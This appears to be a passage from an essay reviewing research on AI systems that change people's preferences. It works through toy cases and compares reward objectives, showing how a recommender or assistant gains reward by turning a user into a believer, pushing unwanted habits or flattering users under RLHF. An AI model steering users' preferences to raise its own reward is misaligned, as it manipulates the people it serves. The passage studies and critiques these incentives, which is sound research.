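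Let *R*(*θ*, *t*) be the rating that a person in state *θ* gives to what happens at step *t*. If the system adds up how satisfied the person is at each moment, its total is

*R*(*θ*₀, 0) + *R*(*θ*₁, 1) + *R*(*θ*₂, 2) + …

where *θ*₀ is the person's state at the start, *θ*₁ their state one step later, and so on. The system can raise this total by doing what the person likes or by changing *θ* so that the person likes what it does.

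Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original views or returns him to them. His ratings depend on his state:

| | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob rates the first exposure at −100. By the next step he is a believer, so he rates each later exposure at 100. The totals depend on how many steps the system plans for:

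| Steps | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a believer. A stronger objection from the original Bob would only raise this threshold. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would still be optimal for horizons of thirteen steps or more. An objective like this creates an influence incentive, because every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

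One could accept the result and say that Bob is better off as a believer because he enjoys the content so much. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires the two Bobs' ratings to be on the same scale, which is hard to establish. One could also let the original Bob strengthen his objection as the horizon grows, so that influencing him is never worthwhile. But then the believer should be able to raise his ratings in response, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop.

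Including Bob's state of mind in a single function, as the fruit-eater's function included the day of the week, doesn't help. Unlike the fruit-eater on Friday and Saturday, the two Bobs rank the same ten steps in opposite orders, so anyone who writes a single function for both has to decide how much each ranking counts.

### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings they count. They test these objectives on Bob and on a man adapted from Parfit's example about poetry. The man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10.

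| Objective | Whose ratings count | Does it make Bob a believer? | Does it push the man into poetry? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each self, for its own step | yes | no | rewards creating selves that are easy to please |
| Final reward | the last self, for every step | yes | yes, until the last step | ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | the first self, for every step | no, but keeps him one if he starts as one | yes | locks in early preferences and can make later selves unhappy |
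| Natural shifts reward | the selves the person would have had without the system | no | yes | gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | each self, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | no | no | rules out most useful influence |
| Myopic reward | the present self, for the next step only | no, but keeps him one if he already is | yes | misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
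| Privileged reward | one self chosen in advance | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | someone has to choose the right self |
| ParetoUD | every self the person could become | no | no | often allows only inaction |

Under the initial-reward objective, the opinions of later selves don't affect the system's reward. This makes the objective look safe, but if Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one and pushes him back if he loses the belief. Retraining the system periodically may not help, since Bob would ask for more of the same if he were still a believer.

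A system with this objective can also change people in ways that make them unhappy. The would-be poet wanted to be a poet at the start, so the system makes him one and keeps encouraging him, however much he comes to hate it. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can get him to two only by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks the amount he originally wanted, but he is anxious and disappointed with himself for missing his new target.

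Under the final-reward objective, the system has a reason to influence Bob even if it plans for only one step. Showing him the content scores 100 because he ends up a believer, while doing nothing scores 10. With the poet, the best policy is to push him until the last step and then stop, presumably because he regains his ambition and looks back on the poetry with approval. Giving weight to future selves, as some philosophers recommend, is risky when a system can choose which future selves there will be.

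Carroll and colleagues think that, under simplifying assumptions, some current training methods resemble these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses something like real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

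The natural-shifts objective counts only the preferences people would have had without the system's influence. Bob would have kept his original views, so only those count. But the poet would also have kept his ambition, so the objective still favours pushing him into poetry. The constrained version prevents this by requiring people's preferences to develop just as they would have without the system. That requirement would also stop a tutor from making a student curious about chemistry, or a therapy chatbot from helping someone to stop wanting to harm themselves.

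### Does it help to plan less far ahead?

A short horizon removed the laundry robot's reason to take over the world, but influencing a person may take much less time. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon has mixed effects.

A system can't learn to influence someone over ten steps if training rewards it only for the next five. A short horizon can also leave too little time to recover the early loss from influence, as with Bob, where recovery takes more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two cognitive states in which the person can't change back. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without the change, influence is the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

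But a system with a short planning horizon can also overlook harm that comes later. Suppose a user likes clickbait at first, then becomes disillusioned and gives lower ratings to everything the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait because it scores best immediately. A system that planned further ahead would account for the lower ratings and choose ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

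The best horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and one system may be capable of several kinds. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could also be long enough to make it worthwhile for the system to turn Bob into a believer.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

The last objective, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a policy only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the original Bob objects to every exposure.

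Diana's case is harder. She is tired and scrolling through bad news, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. After exercising, she is energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give tired Diana the same ratings as the original Bob, and energetic Diana the same ratings as the believer, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to influencing Bob. If they are right, no rule that considers only the ratings and how they change can get both cases right. Under ParetoUD, the trainer would not nudge Diana.

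Yet it does allow the system to frighten the man about dehydration. Whatever target he has, he would rather drink two units than one, so none of his selves objects. He can rate how much he drinks and how he feels about it, but he can't object directly to the system changing his target by frightening him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people rate such changes, and suggest adding this.

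ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the original Bob would welcome a tool that helps him check rumours. If the believer would hate it, the rule forbids it, even though Bob would become a believer only if the system made him one. A system that can change people in many ways may therefore be allowed to do very little.

The rule also depends on how inaction is defined, which is difficult for a news feed because it has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, but they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They also suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a conspiracy recommender, but too strict for a personal trainer that people have chosen to use.

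### Which changes are legitimate?

Diana's and Bob's cases suggest that it matters how a preference changes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation and proposes a new field to study how AI systems affect preferences. Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second danger is easy to overlook. An assistant that suggests hobbies based only on what its user already likes could keep them from discovering something new, even if it never manipulates anyone.

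One test of legitimacy is how far people direct a change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. If Diana signs up for a trainer because she wants to exercise more, and can cancel whenever she likes, the change in her preferences passes easily. Bob never asked for his views to change and may not notice that they are changing. A feed that gradually gets someone interested in gardening is harder to classify, because they didn't set out to become a gardener but could have scrolled past the videos.

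The test is less useful when a change removes the person's wish to reverse it. Bob may be able to switch off the recommendations at any time, but once he believes the theories he won't want to. Asking for consent in advance helps only partly, since people may agree to a small change that makes them more willing to accept the next one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, sets out working criteria for deciding whether a conversation has distorted someone's values. Several kinds of change don't count as distortion:

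- The user reflects on the model's view, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values.
- The model helps the user to put into words values they already held.
- The user held a moral position because of a factual mistake, and gives it up when the model corrects the mistake.

These criteria are specific enough to apply to transcripts, and they sensibly allow people to learn from a conversation. But the first relies heavily on what users feel. Alice might sincerely say that her relaxed attitude to food is her own, but she could be saying so because the assistant reassured her. It would help to know whether the assistant gave her accurate information and whether she had a chance to hear the other side, but it is unclear how much of this is enough.

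### Judging the system by its role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles instead of with preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system should help to negotiate its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences alone are an incomplete guide to what matters to them. A reward function based on preferences may be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries. It is less suitable for an assistant that helps someone for years, because that person's preferences will change and may conflict from one context to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge such a system by the ideal of a good assistant.

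The system's role, which the ratings leave out, could explain the difference between Diana and Bob. Encouraging reluctant people to exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, but turning people into conspiracy theorists isn't part of any respectable recommender's job.

Roles are less helpful when an assistant has several. When Alice orders fast food, a good waiter would bring it, a good dietitian would remind her of her plan, and a good friend might do either. A general-purpose assistant may have to be all three. The ideal of a good assistant rules out manipulating her but doesn't settle what to do about her order. The stakeholders would have to agree on that, and a food delivery company might want a different standard than Alice's doctor would.

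Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn about a simpler remedy, giving the system a separate reward function for each context and letting the user choose the context. If the system adds up its rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to steer people towards the ones where it scores well. For example, if an assistant scores 9 for ordering a pizza and 6 for planning a healthy meal, it could score more by persuading Alice to ask for pizza instead of healthy meals.

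They suggest extending Thornley's idea of incomplete preferences. The assistant would have preferences between courses of events in which Alice makes the same kinds of request at the same times, but none between those in which her requests differ. It would still try to plan her meals well, but would not prefer that she ask for pizza orders instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that the training method for Thornley's agents may not work for this purpose. Even if it did, the assistant could change Alice's preferences by accident.

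### Setting limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is unrealistic to try to avoid influence altogether. People work out what they want partly by using tools, talking to others and answering questions, so almost any AI system that people use regularly will affect their preferences. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their alternative is for a system to pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

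- Coherence: the system doesn't create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- Endorsement: when the person looks back at the end, they don't object too much to what happened.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from a chosen baseline.
- Accuracy: the system isn't expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
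- Open options: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it preserves their ability to choose later.

The accuracy limit separates Bob from Diana, which the ratings alone couldn't do. Conspiracy content would give Bob false beliefs, whereas Diana can learn to enjoy exercise without being wrong about anything. The limit also rules out telling Alice that fast food is harmless. But the assistant could get her to care less about her health without giving her any false beliefs, and Kanwal and Tran apply the limit only to factual errors. The endorsement limit won't protect her either, because she is satisfied at the end.

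That leaves bounded influence to do much of the work. Let *d*ₜ be the distance at step *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those they would have under the baseline. The limit has two parts:

*d*ₜ ≤ *δ* at every step, and *d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*_T ≤ *B*

The first part prevents sudden shifts, and the second limits the total distance, summed over every step, so a lasting change keeps adding to it. A shift of 0.1 that lasts for 100 steps adds 10 to the total, while a shift of 0.5 that lasts for ten steps adds only 5. If *δ* is 0.5, both satisfy the first part, so the rule could be stricter about a mild but lasting taste for opera than about a stronger craving that a salesman creates for an afternoon.

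The choice of baseline matters even more. Diana's AI trainer changes her preferences a great deal compared with having no trainer, but may hardly change them compared with having a human one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor could be the right comparison in education. They also recognise that a baseline of no intervention can protect preferences that arise from addiction or prejudice. They leave designers to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of each limit, and accept that people must still decide which changes count as improvements.

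A system that only slightly and temporarily influences what people want could use a simpler model of their preferences, while one that people use for a long time, and that adapts to them, would need stronger safeguards.

Checking whether a system stays within such limits would be difficult. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison, and their estimate of the effect of hidden persuasion on support for the monthly payment still ranged from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. A limit on influence is meant to protect each user, and there is no control group for a single user. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people often gave different answers to the same question when nobody was trying to influence them, so a small change in one person's answers would be weak evidence that an AI system had caused it.
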